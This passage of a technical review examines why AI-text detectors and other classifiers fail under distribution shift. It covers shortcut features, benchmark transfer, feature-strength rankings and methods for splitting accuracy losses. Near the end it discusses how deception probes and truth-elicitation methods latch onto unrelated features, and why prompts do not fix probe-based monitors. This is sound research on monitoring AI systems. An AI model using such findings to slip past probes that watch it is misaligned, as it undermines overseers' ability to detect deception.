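Unlike topics, the generator (the language model that wrote a text) and the prompt exist only for machine-written texts, so researchers can't balance generators across labels. A new generator mainly changes what the machine-written texts are like, but it can also cause confounding shift indirectly, for instance if the old generator wrote longer texts than people do and the new one writes shorter texts. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey, notes that ChatGPT tends to write more than people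 do when given the same prompts, and that detectors trained without controlling for length tend to flag long human texts. Prompts can have a similar effect. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (2024) found that detectors trained on text from only a few prompts learn cues specific to those prompts.

### Leaving out one kind of text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with standard training on four benchmarks. The model roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors published with three of those benchmarks, so its failures on new data aren't due to its being a weak detector.

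Their main test uses MAGE, a benchmark of 437,000 texts from ten domains (such as news, Yelp reviews and online debates) and 27 generators. They report ROC-AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks machine-written texts above human-written ones. Their second measure is the detection rate, the share of machine-written texts a classifier catches when its cut-off wrongly flags only 1% of human-written texts. On new texts from all ten domains, the larger version of RoBERTa had a ROC-AUC of 0.982 and a detection rate of 80.1%.

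In the leave-one-domain-out test, a classifier was trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth, for each domain in turn. Average ROC-AUC fell to 0.934 and the average detection rate fell to 58.8%, ranging from 27.4% on one news domain to 86.6% on the debates. These figures are rough, because each domain had at most 500 human test texts and the five most machine-like of them determine the cut-off.

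This test includes unseen topics but no unseen generators. It also doesn't reverse a link between topic and label, since the detector saw no texts on the new topic in training. Other links may still change, such as the one between length and label. If people write longer texts than machines in nine domains and shorter ones in the tenth, a detector that relies on length will fail in the tenth, and the test can't distinguish this failure from the effect of an unfamiliar topic.

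The detection rate also assumes that someone resets the cut-off for each new domain, which requires human texts from that domain. Without this, the detector wrongly flags many human texts. It gave 60.4% of those from unseen domains a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Almost all its predictions, human or machine, were this confident, but only 69% of the confident ones were correct, and nearly all the errors were on human texts. The detector still scored most machine texts higher than most human ones, but most human texts also scored above the old cut-off.

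The same thing happened on another MAGE test set, in which both the domains and the generator (GPT-4) were new. ROC-AUC was still 0.969, but accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 89.2% to 76.0%.

### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Shen and colleagues also tested each detector on the other benchmarks. IntelLabs contains peer reviews from machine learning conferences, FAID contains academic texts, and MIRAGE contains texts from five domains and 17 generators. Each entry gives the ROC-AUC, followed by the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

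| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

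Topics and generators both change in these tests, and any link between the label and length or formatting may change too. The meaning of the label also differs. MIRAGE labels human text as machine-written if a model has polished it, while FAID has a separate class for texts that people and machines wrote together, which the two-way score groups with machine-written text. The drops in performance therefore can't all be attributed to confounding shift.

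Detectors trained on other datasets scored at least 0.931 on IntelLabs but at most 0.605 on MAGE. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text did better on MAGE, at 0.725, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the older generators in that benchmark.

New data doesn't always lower a detector's score. The MAGE detector had a detection rate of 89.6% on HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions, which is higher than its rate on MAGE itself. Judging by the scores, HC3 was a much easier test than leaving out one domain, although Shen and colleagues call it harder because the generator changes as well as the topic.

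### Pooling benchmarks and adapting to the target

To test whether training on several benchmarks makes a detector less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, Shen and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. The best pooled detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.997 on IntelLabs, 0.610 on MAGE, 0.828 on FAID and 0.868 on MIRAGE. Compared with the best detector trained on a single other benchmark, its score was higher by 0.002 on IntelLabs, 0.005 on MAGE and 0.040 on MIRAGE, but lower by 0.092 on FAID. The gain on MIRAGE may come from model size, since a smaller pooled detector scored 0.827, almost the same as the 0.828 of the best single-source detector, which was equally small.

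This comparison is a little unfair to pooling, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which single benchmark would transfer best. The best pooled detector beat the average single-source detector on all four targets, by 0.02 to 0.08.

A few labeled texts from the new domain helped somewhat more. Shen and colleagues added a small set of trainable parameters to RoBERTa and froze the rest. In each training round, they updated these parameters in three steps on ten human and ten machine texts from one training domain. They then adjusted the parameters' starting values so that the same three steps would work better next time. To adapt the detector to a new domain, they ran three such steps on 20 labeled texts from it. In the leave-one-domain-out test, this raised the average detection rate from 58.8% to 62.5%, although the rate fell in three of the ten domains.

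Combining the adapted detector with the original one raised the average to 69.0%, with gains in nine of the ten domains. The formula for combining them gives the original detector more weight the closer its score is to 0 or 1. Nearly all of the original detector's scores are that extreme, so the adapted detector mostly changes the order of texts about which the original was already almost certain. Shen and colleagues chose this formula because it did best on these same ten domains, so 69.0% is probably a little high. It is still well below the 80.1% on familiar domains.

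### New generators compared with new kinds of text

FAID is more informative than the benchmark matrix because it tests new generators and new kinds of text separately. A RoBERTa classifier trained on student theses and paper abstracts labeled each text as human, machine or mixed. Its accuracy was 93.7% on familiar material, 92.7% with new generators, 72.7% on English-exam essays by familiar generators, and 67.7% when both changed. The new kind of text lowered accuracy far more than the new generators did. Further training on labeled essays raised the 72.7% to 91.5%.

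*Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (Doughman, Afzal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a much simpler detector, a logistic regression on 14 measures of how predictable a text's words are to a language model. Trained on paper abstracts, the detector had an F1 of 0.95 on abstracts by ChatGPT, 0.92 on abstracts by a generator it hadn't been trained on, and 0.60 on essays by ChatGPT. But it scored only 0.79 on abstracts by GPT-3.5, even though its training data included text from both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

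The same kind of detector, trained on student essays, had an F1 of 0.91 on essays but only 0.53 on scientific abstracts from the IDMGSP dataset. This test changed the kind of text and also added a second generator, Galactica, so it doesn't show which change caused the drop.

Doughman and colleagues also warn that detectors tend to misclassify easy-to-read texts, which would be a problem for schoolwork. Their evidence is that the regression trained on abstracts detected machine-written essays well when they were hard to read and less well when they were easy. But it misclassified human-written essays at every level of difficulty, so the result is better evidence about missed machine text than about which students the detector would falsely accuse.

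### Linguistic features and transfer

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) changed the prompt, the generator or the dataset while keeping the other two fixed. They started with 12,000 human-written abstracts, news articles, reviews and answers to questions. For each one, seven generators wrote a text on the same topic with each of six prompts, which also specified the length. Topic therefore never predicted the label. They removed obvious signs of machine writing, such as bullet points, then fine-tuned small versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa on one combination of prompt, generator and dataset at a time.

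Changing the prompt had little effect on accuracy, except with the prompt that included three human-written examples, where average accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%. Detectors trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Accuracy fell most when the dataset changed, and detectors trained on abstracts averaged as little as 57% on news. Because the texts were matched by topic, a change in the link between topic and label cannot explain this drop.

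To look for other explanations, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features. For each feature, they took the difference between human and machine texts in training and subtracted the same difference at test. The result shows how far the link between that feature and the label has changed. They then correlated it with accuracy. These are the features with the strongest overall correlations, given without their signs:

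| What changed | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Passive voice, 0.11 | Present tense, 0.12 |
| Generator | Past tense, 0.42 | The pronoun "it", 0.39 |
| Dataset | Passive voice, 0.30 | Passive voice, 0.29 |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.42, corresponds to only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. Some correlations were above 0.7 in particular settings, such as the one for short sentences in reviews by Llama, but with 80 features and many settings, some high values are likely by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, several features remained significant when the prompt or generator changed, but none did when the dataset changed, which reduced accuracy the most.

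The method may also miss features that matter. Moving from abstracts to news changes a feature's value by about as much as moving from news to abstracts, but in the opposite direction. If both moves reduced accuracy equally, the linear correlation between the change in the feature and the change in accuracy would be close to zero. A detector may therefore have used some of the weakly correlated features as shortcuts. Strong correlations also don't prove that a detector used a feature.

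*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found that the features that most influenced its detectors' decisions differed markedly between PAN CLEF and COLING. A short list of features is therefore unlikely to explain transfer in general.

### Line breaks that reveal the author

Formatting allows a more direct test of whether a shortcut causes the failure, because researchers can remove it without changing the words. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examines ten sets of scientific texts. In three sets of arXiv abstracts, most human texts had kept the line breaks from their source files, while most machine texts had no line breaks. Four measures of spacing and punctuation style alone separated human from machine texts almost perfectly in two of these sets and very well in the third.

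RoBERTa scored an F1 of at least 0.995 on each of these sets. On four benchmarks without the formatting difference, it scored 0.333, which is what a detector gets on balanced data by labeling every text the same. DeBERTa, whose software removes line breaks before the model processes the text, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv sets.

The researchers then gave all the texts the same formatting and retrained RoBERTa. Its average F1 on the four other benchmarks rose to 0.652, while its F1 on the arXiv sets fell by 0.225, to about 0.77. The gap between the two shrank from 66 points to about 12. The original tests had changed the texts and generators as well as the link between formatting and label, but this comparison shows that the change in that link accounted for most of the gap.

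It probably also explains the steepest fall in Doughman and colleagues' experiments. Their RoBERTa detector, trained on arXiv abstracts from one of the same collections, dropped from 0.99 to 0.33 on IDMGSP. The IDMGSP texts were also scientific abstracts, so the subject had hardly changed. In an analysis of the detector, punctuation and whitespace were among its most influential cues.

Formatting doesn't explain poor transfer everywhere. Across all ten sets, how well surface features separated the classes didn't predict how much detectors' performance dropped on other sets, although ten sets are too few to rule out a relation. Length, which people often suspect first, was a fairly strong cue in only two of the ten.

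Removing one known cue may also leave others from the same source. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) found that the name of each text's source alone could separate human from machine texts almost perfectly in a Russian collection.

### Whether human writing is too varied for a two-class detector

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, argue that the problem lies in training detectors to separate two classes. Machine texts, they say, come from a limited number of models and resemble one another, whereas human texts vary too much for any training set to cover. A two-class detector learns a boundary that fits the human texts it has seen, so it can easily misclassify new kinds of human text as machine-written. They propose learning what machine text looks like and treating everything else as human.

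In one version of the method, training pulls RoBERTa's vectors for machine texts towards a common centre, and the detector classifies texts far from that centre as human. This version had a ROC-AUC of 0.983 on DeepFake (an earlier name for MAGE), compared with 0.890 for an ordinary two-class output. On unseen domains it scored 0.979, while DeTeCtive, an earlier detector, scored 0.765. Human texts were also more spread out, with an average distance of 0.47 between them, compared with 0.30 between machine texts.

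The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Shen and colleagues' plain two-class RoBERTa scored 0.982 on MAGE, practically the same as the new method, and averaged 0.934 on unseen domains. The two teams may have split the data differently, but the advantage on new domains looks closer to 5 points than to 21. The measured spread comes from a version of RoBERTa that had already been trained to group similar texts together, so it isn't neutral evidence either. Part of the method's training also uses human texts, so it isn't purely one-class.

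Zeng and colleagues also prove that if real human writing differs enough from the training sample, some two-class detector will do almost perfectly on the training data but badly in practice. The theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning would produce that detector. A similar argument would apply to machine texts if new generators wrote differently enough. The new method did do worse on unseen generators (0.90 to 0.95) than on unseen domains (0.96 to 0.98).

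The best support for their view is Shen and colleagues' finding that the detector rated 60.4% of human texts from new domains as almost certainly machine-written. However, a shortcut could cause the same errors. If a detector has learned to associate line breaks with human authors, it will classify human texts that lack line breaks as machine-written. Other detectors also make the opposite error, classifying machine texts as human. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three public detectors that correctly identified over 95% of human texts but, on some sets, only 20% to 40% of machine texts.

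Xia and colleagues' matched texts would allow a better test, because topic and obvious formatting no longer separate the classes. If the variety of human writing is the main problem, a detector trained on abstracts and tested on news should mostly err by labeling human articles as machine-written. The reported accuracies combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether this happens.

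## Which of two matching properties a classifier learns

Training on two cells and testing on the other two shows which property a classifier learns when both fit the training labels. Suppose all the texts labeled X are Spanish passages containing computer code, and all those labeled Y are English prose. Sorting by language and sorting by code give every training text the same label and disagree only on the two missing cells:

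| Text | In training | Label if sorted by language | Label if sorted by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | Yes | X | X |
| English prose | Yes | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | No | X | Y |
| English code | No | Y | X |

A 2026 study of feature strength ran this test on hundreds of pairs of properties, or features. A language model fine-tuned on Spanish code and English prose sorted the unseen texts by language.

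The study covers 37 features with two values each. They range from easily visible ones, such as text in capitals, to ones about content, such as whether a passage contains a false claim. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, the researchers could produce passages with all four combinations of values for 663. They trained on each pair in both directions (for instance, Spanish code against English prose, and English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right values of both features.

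The researchers compared two kinds of classifier, a fine-tuned language model and a linear probe. To fine-tune the model, they gave it passages, told it that each belonged to category X or Y without saying what these meant, and trained it to answer with the right letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that leaves the language model unchanged and learns a weighted sum of its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

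### From log-odds to a strength score

For a Spanish essay, the log-odds towards language are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of X to the probability of Y. For English code, the ratio is inverted because the label that fits the language is Y. The study averages the two log-odds. If a classifier gave the label that fits the language a probability of 0.99 in one case and 0.90 in the other, the log-odds would be 4.6 and 2.2 nats, and the average 3.4. A negative average would mean that the classifier had sorted by whether the text was code.

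In one test, the training texts were emotional passages with false claims and neutral passages without any. The resulting classifier labeled an emotional but accurate text as emotional with log-odds of 10.4. It labeled a neutral text about the tides, in which every sentence was false, as not emotional with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1. The log-odds for these two texts average 8.0 nats in favour of tone.

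The study then gives each feature a single number, its strength s, so that the result of a contest is roughly the difference between two strengths:

average log-odds towards A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Strengths work much like chess ratings, in that only the differences between them matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language beats code by 7 nats and code beats false claims by 5. If code has strength 0, language has 7 and false claims have −5, so the predicted margin of language over false claims is 7 − (−5) = 12 nats. Adding 100 to all three strengths would not change this prediction. In the study, each feature was compared with about 36 others, so no set of strengths fit the results exactly, and the researchers chose the strengths that minimised the squared errors.

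To test the score, they left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Length barely predicted the winner (0.53, where chance is 0.50), and a predictor based on the words in the passages reached about 0.67. The results were also consistent with a single ranking. With fine-tuning, when A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time.

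These predictions cover new pairings of features whose strengths were already measured in dozens of other pairings. Someone who wants to predict whether a news classifier would learn authorship rather than authenticity would first have to test each against several features already on the scale.

### Strong and weak features

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (digits in place of some letters), both of which are visible throughout a passage. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and the writer referring to itself as an AI. A passage counted as lying if it stated at least one clearly false claim as fact, so this feature is closer to whether a news article is true than to whether a reviewer is sincere. Sycophancy meant going along with a user's mistaken claim instead of correcting it.

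False claims ranked low, which fits the news experiments, where classifiers readily relied on authorship. But a language model wrote nearly all the text in the study, so the study didn't measure how strongly classifiers rely on whether a human or a machine wrote a text.

The ranking was similar in other models. On 100 of the pairs, the researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including two from other developers. The rank correlations were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The researchers also reran the contests involving lying, sycophancy and similar features on Qwen3.6-27B. All of these features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmful advice gained a lot and the others, including lying, gained less, so a larger model reduces the problem but does not remove it.

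The researchers tested whether classifiers had learned the other feature instead of false claims because the passages contained too few false claims. They made the losing feature more blatant, which for lying meant making every sentence an outrageous falsehood. Across all the features they could intensify, this moved fine-tuned classifiers towards the losing feature by 3.7 nats on average and probes by only 0.2. Under fine-tuning, it reversed 58% of the close results but none of the decisive ones, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats.

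The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. An automated research system and a coding assistant ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the generation of the passages, which they only spot-checked. Text written to order may also display a feature more plainly than ordinary text does. The passages had matching lengths in the two unseen cells but not in the training cells, so length could have been a third property that correlated with the label in training. This is a minor concern because length did not predict which property the classifiers learned.

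### Near-ties and reversed pairings

A single score per feature works poorly when two features are about equally strong. In about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on such pairs, the classifier gave nearly every text the same label with high confidence, which averaging hides. For example, a classifier that always gives X a probability of 0.99 has log-odds towards language of 4.6 on Spanish prose and −4.6 on English code, which average to zero. A classifier that weighs both features equally could also average zero. Testers should therefore look at the two cells separately. They should also train several times, because retraining on the same data sometimes changed which of two similarly strong features the classifier favoured.

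The score is also based on the assumption that the direction of the pairing makes no difference. This was usually true, with clear exceptions. The classifier learned mood when the researchers fine-tuned it on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when they paired confident with sad and hedged with happy. Whether it learned sycophancy or hedging also depended on the direction. Most of the affected features were correlated in the model's activations, but direction made no such difference for other correlated features, and the researchers found no rule for when it does.

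### What makes a feature easy to learn

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that Spanish shifts a passage's average activations by a vector a and English by −a, while code shifts them by b and prose by −b. Measured from the overall average, Spanish code then lies at a + b and English prose at −a − b. A simple probe scores a new text by its position along the line between the two, whose direction is a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score is

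(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

When a is longer than b, the score is positive and the probe sorts by language. Each feature's strength is therefore the squared length of its vector, that is, how much the feature changes the activations. The measured strengths of probes followed this pattern closely. Reversing the pairing, by training on English code and Spanish prose, gives the same difference of squares. This fits the finding that the reversal changed which property the classifier learned almost only under fine-tuning.

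The fine-tuning results are harder to explain. A feature's strength under fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.63 with its effect on the activations averaged over the passage, and 0.85 with its effect on the activations at the last position before the answer. Inserted strings were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest, perhaps because a fine-tuned model can learn to pick out a single informative place in a text.

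The idea that networks prefer the property easiest to read from their activations is older, and the first evidence for it came from images. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on coloured, textured shapes. A linear classifier applied to the untrained networks' activations recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. After training, the networks mainly represented colour when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, and mainly shape when shape and texture both did.

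A network can rely more on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of binary digits containing two cues. A linear rule could extract the easy cue, while the difficult one required combining several digits. The difficult cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when it matched only 80% of the time. In the earlier calculation with authorship and authenticity, by contrast, the classifier relied more on the better predictor.

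Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial data in which they could adjust both, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, so that sensible use of a correlated cue didn't count as bias. Linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce this bias, and it was stronger in deeper networks. In one setting, networks relied too much on a feature that was right 85% of the time and too little on one that was right 90% of the time, because the first feature's signal in the input was 64 times as large.

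*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) is the closest forerunner of the strength score for language models. The researchers fine-tuned several models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The target feature was a grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious feature was a simpler property that co-occurred with it in training, such as sentence length or a particular word. They measured how hard each feature was to extract by its minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who has the model's representations of the sentences. The number is low when a classifier quickly learns to detect the feature.

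Lovering and colleagues then added sentences that had the spurious feature but broke the rule, and recorded the smallest share of them at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer such sentences the model needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model). When the target was easier to extract, models learned it even if the two features coincided perfectly in training. They note that they haven't shown the relation to be causal. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later extended the idea to training by reward.

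How easily a model can extract a property depends on its pretraining data. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each version on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", coincided with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Most versions could learn the grammatical feature when it alone determined the label. When both features fit the labels, only the public version relied on the grammatical one at all regularly, and it still often used the surface feature. So a model that can detect a property won't necessarily use it when another property also fits the labels.

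Some surface features had more influence than others. Most versions ignored sentence length in favour of grammar, but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. The preference for capitalisation resembles the high rank of leetspeak in 2026. Length may not be as weak in ordinary texts, because these tasks used short artificial sentences and grammatical features far simpler than truth.

### Getting a classifier to learn the weaker feature

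The easiest remedy in the feature-strength study was to say in the prompt what the labels meant. For example, the prompt told the model to sort passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else, instead of asking for category X or Y. Compared with a neutral prompt of similar form, naming a feature moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which they had favoured the other feature. With the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked well even when the named feature was lying. However, the shift doesn't always change which feature a classifier favours, and classifiers relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) had already found that simple explanations could steer which feature a model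 used when it learned from examples in its prompt.

Naming the property in the instruction barely affected the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. The fine-tuned model's answers changed, but the averaged activations for the passage hardly did. Someone monitoring a model with probes therefore can't rely on a better prompt to fix an ambiguous training set.

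A second remedy was to add counterexamples with the two feature combinations missing from the training set, labeled by the weaker feature. If the developer wants the classifier to detect code, these would be Spanish prose labeled as prose and English code labeled as code. For both fine-tuning and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training set. If that holds generally, a developer who enlarges a training set tenfold with matched texts doesn't need ten times as many counterexamples.

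Earlier papers report counterexamples as a share of the training set, but each kept the size of that set fixed, so the number of counterexamples could explain their results equally well. Warstadt and colleagues found that on one task RoBERTa switched to the grammatical feature when 0.1% of the training sentences, or 10 out of 10,000, contradicted the surface feature. Versions pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 1%, or 100 sentences. Applying the 0.1% share to a set of a million texts would suggest that 1,000 counterexamples are needed, which may be far more than necessary.

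Developers can often find texts for only one of the missing cells. The researchers tested this case by training classifiers on three cells and holding out the fourth. The extra cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and recovered the fourth cell in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved lying and similar features, and the extra cell hardly helped against leetspeak.

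Adding a third cell to the training data can fail because more than one rule can still fit the labels. Suppose a developer who wants to detect code adds Spanish prose, labeled as prose. Language alone no longer predicts the training labels, but the rule "code only if the text is also Spanish" fits them perfectly and misclassifies all English code. A similar rule would explain why the large RoBERTa did so badly in the news experiment when only one cell was missing from training. For example, if the training data contains human-written real news and both human-written and machine-written fake news, the rule "fake if it looks false or if a machine wrote it" makes no training errors but labels all machine-written real news as fake.

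This also affects how to read the results of Lovering and colleagues, who added sentences from one of the two missing cells, the one with the spurious feature but not the target. Their English experiments had no test sentences from the other cell because these were difficult to generate, so a model that accepted a sentence only if it had both features would have scored perfectly. In their experiments with number sequences, which tested all four cells, some models did fail on sequences that had the target without the spurious feature. To learn to rely on the target alone, a model may therefore need a larger share of counterexamples than they report for English.

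### When other features are more salient than truth

Methods meant to identify true statements can also pick up a feature that doesn't predict truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that try to get correct answers from a language model without correct labels for the task. It applied prompts and probes to Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning. One test used political statements from the LIAR dataset, where political leaning and truth were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from all but one family of methods matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth.

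That may be partly because a model without access to evidence cannot judge many of these statements, whereas it can recognise a left-wing opinion from the wording. A second test is less open to this objection because it compares the same problems with and without a distracting feature. The model had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. Adding a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

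Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model than the other features, but they infer this from the size of the drop, without a separate measure of salience such as description length. An unsure model might also reasonably treat a professor's answer as evidence. The other 2026 study found that sycophancy had low strength, but this doesn't conflict with the result here, because the feature in that study was a reply's failure to correct a user rather than agreement with an answer printed in the prompt.

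Probes for deception by AI systems have similar trouble with unrelated features. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on the difference between a model's activations under two contrasting instructions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. In the feature-strength study, by contrast, naming a feature barely affected the probe. Natarajan and colleagues' probes learned partly from the contrast between instructions, whereas the feature-strength study put the same instruction before the texts of both classes. If that instruction mostly shifts all their activations in the same way, the difference between the classes, from which a probe learns, is unchanged.

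## Working out why accuracy fell on the new dataset

Accuracy can fall on a new dataset for at least five reasons, and several can apply at once. The classifier may have relied on a shortcut whose link with the label has changed. The new texts may differ from the training texts in other ways. The classifier may still rank texts well but use the wrong cut-off to turn its scores into labels. The labels may mean something different in the new dataset. Or the new texts may contain too little evidence of the intended property for any classifier to do well.

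| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed link with a shortcut | Reweight the old cell accuracies to the new cell shares | The reweighted accuracy is close to the new one |
| Unfamiliar texts | Compare the same cell in both datasets | Accuracy within cells is lower, mostly on texts unlike the old ones |
| Misplaced cut-off | Use a ranking measure, then try other cut-offs | The ranking is still good, and a new cut-off restores accuracy |
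| Labels with another meaning | Have the same people relabel samples from both datasets | They disagree with the original labels mainly in one dataset |
| No usable signal | Train a new classifier on the new dataset | It does badly too |

### Splitting the fall in two

Suppose a news classifier is right on 90% of matched texts, where label and confounder have their usual pairing, and on 40% of mismatched ones. In the old dataset 80% of the texts are matched, so its accuracy is

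0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80

In the new dataset only 20% are matched, and the two accuracies are 85% and 35%:

0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.45

To split this fall of 35 points, combine the old accuracies with the new shares:

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.50

The changed link therefore accounts for 30 points of the drop in accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.50, and lower accuracy within the cells accounts for the other 5. If the texts within each cell had stayed the same, as Sun and colleagues assume, accuracy within the cells would not have changed except by chance. Unfamiliar texts, a misplaced cut-off or different labels could all have contributed to the 5-point drop. Like a resampling test, this breakdown doesn't show which feature of the confounder caused the 30-point drop.

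The example merges four cells into two groups, which is valid only if the mix within each group stays the same. If the matched texts went from half fake to mostly fake, the calculation would need all four cells.

The order of the steps can also affect how much of the loss is attributed to each cause. Suppose accuracy had stayed at 90% on matched texts and dropped to 30% on mismatched texts, for an overall accuracy of 42%. If we change the shares first, we attribute 30 of the 38 points lost to the link and 8 to the cells. If we change the accuracies first, we attribute 36 to the link and 2 to the cells. Six points of the loss occur only when both the shares and the accuracies change, so it is best to report both results.

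Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a more general method that also works when some kinds of text are missing from one dataset. They compare the classifier's errors only on cases that are common in both datasets, and separately count losses on cases that are rare or absent in training. To find the common cases, they train a second classifier to tell the old data from the new, and treat the cases it cannot confidently place as common. They tested the method on census data and satellite images. It may be harder to use on text, because a language model can often identify which dataset a text came from, which leaves few common cases.

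An average can also hide a large loss on a small share of the texts. An average loss of 5 points within cells could come from a 50-point loss on a tenth of the texts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore supplements the usual two-part split with a search for subgroups with large losses, then looks for the variables that explain each loss.

### Uncertainty in small cells

If each test set in the example has 500 texts, the old one contains only 100 mismatched texts, and their accuracy gets a weight of 0.8 in the reweighted score. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the part of the drop due to the changed link and 9 points for the part due to lower accuracy within cells. The changed link clearly reduced accuracy, but the 5-point loss within cells could be due to chance. Testing the classifier on 250 matched and 250 mismatched texts from the old source would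 reduce the margin for the within-cell loss to about 6 points.

A bootstrap gives such margins without formulas. The tester resamples the texts in each cell with replacement a few thousand times and repeats the whole calculation each time. If one author wrote several texts, those texts are not independent, so the tester should resample authors instead.

Verma redrew the test articles from the fake-news corpus 2,000 times and obtained an interval of 0.988 to 0.993 for the word-based classifier's F1. This interval covers only the chance variation from drawing test articles from that corpus, and the classifier's F1 on unseen topics was far below it. Retraining the classifier adds more variation, and measuring it requires several training runs.

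### Cut-offs and rankings

Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on some topics of the corpus and tested it on others. Its F1 was 0.999 on a random split and 0.26 on the topic split. It caught almost every fake article in the topic split but also labeled about 77% of the real ones fake. It still scored most fake articles higher than most real ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.965. With the best cut-off, F1 would have been 0.80.

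Restoring the original share of fake articles, without moving the cut-off, raised F1 to 0.69. Labeling every article fake would have scored 0.63 on the same data, so the increase is weak evidence of a partial recovery. A tester should always calculate what such a trivial rule would score.

DistilBERT also ranked articles less well than on the random split, where its ROC-AUC had been 1.000. Verma measures this loss mainly by average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, which fell from 1.000 to 0.871. Average precision needs no cut-off, but it depends on the share of fake articles, which was much lower in the topic split, so part of the fall could occur without any change in how well the classifier separates the classes. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on that share, and by this measure too DistilBERT lost more than the word-based classifier, whose ROC-AUC fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987.

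The training data gave no sign of the failure, as DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics. Confidence is no better for detecting such failures, since the detector that Shen and colleagues trained was almost always confident on unseen domains, even when it was wrong.

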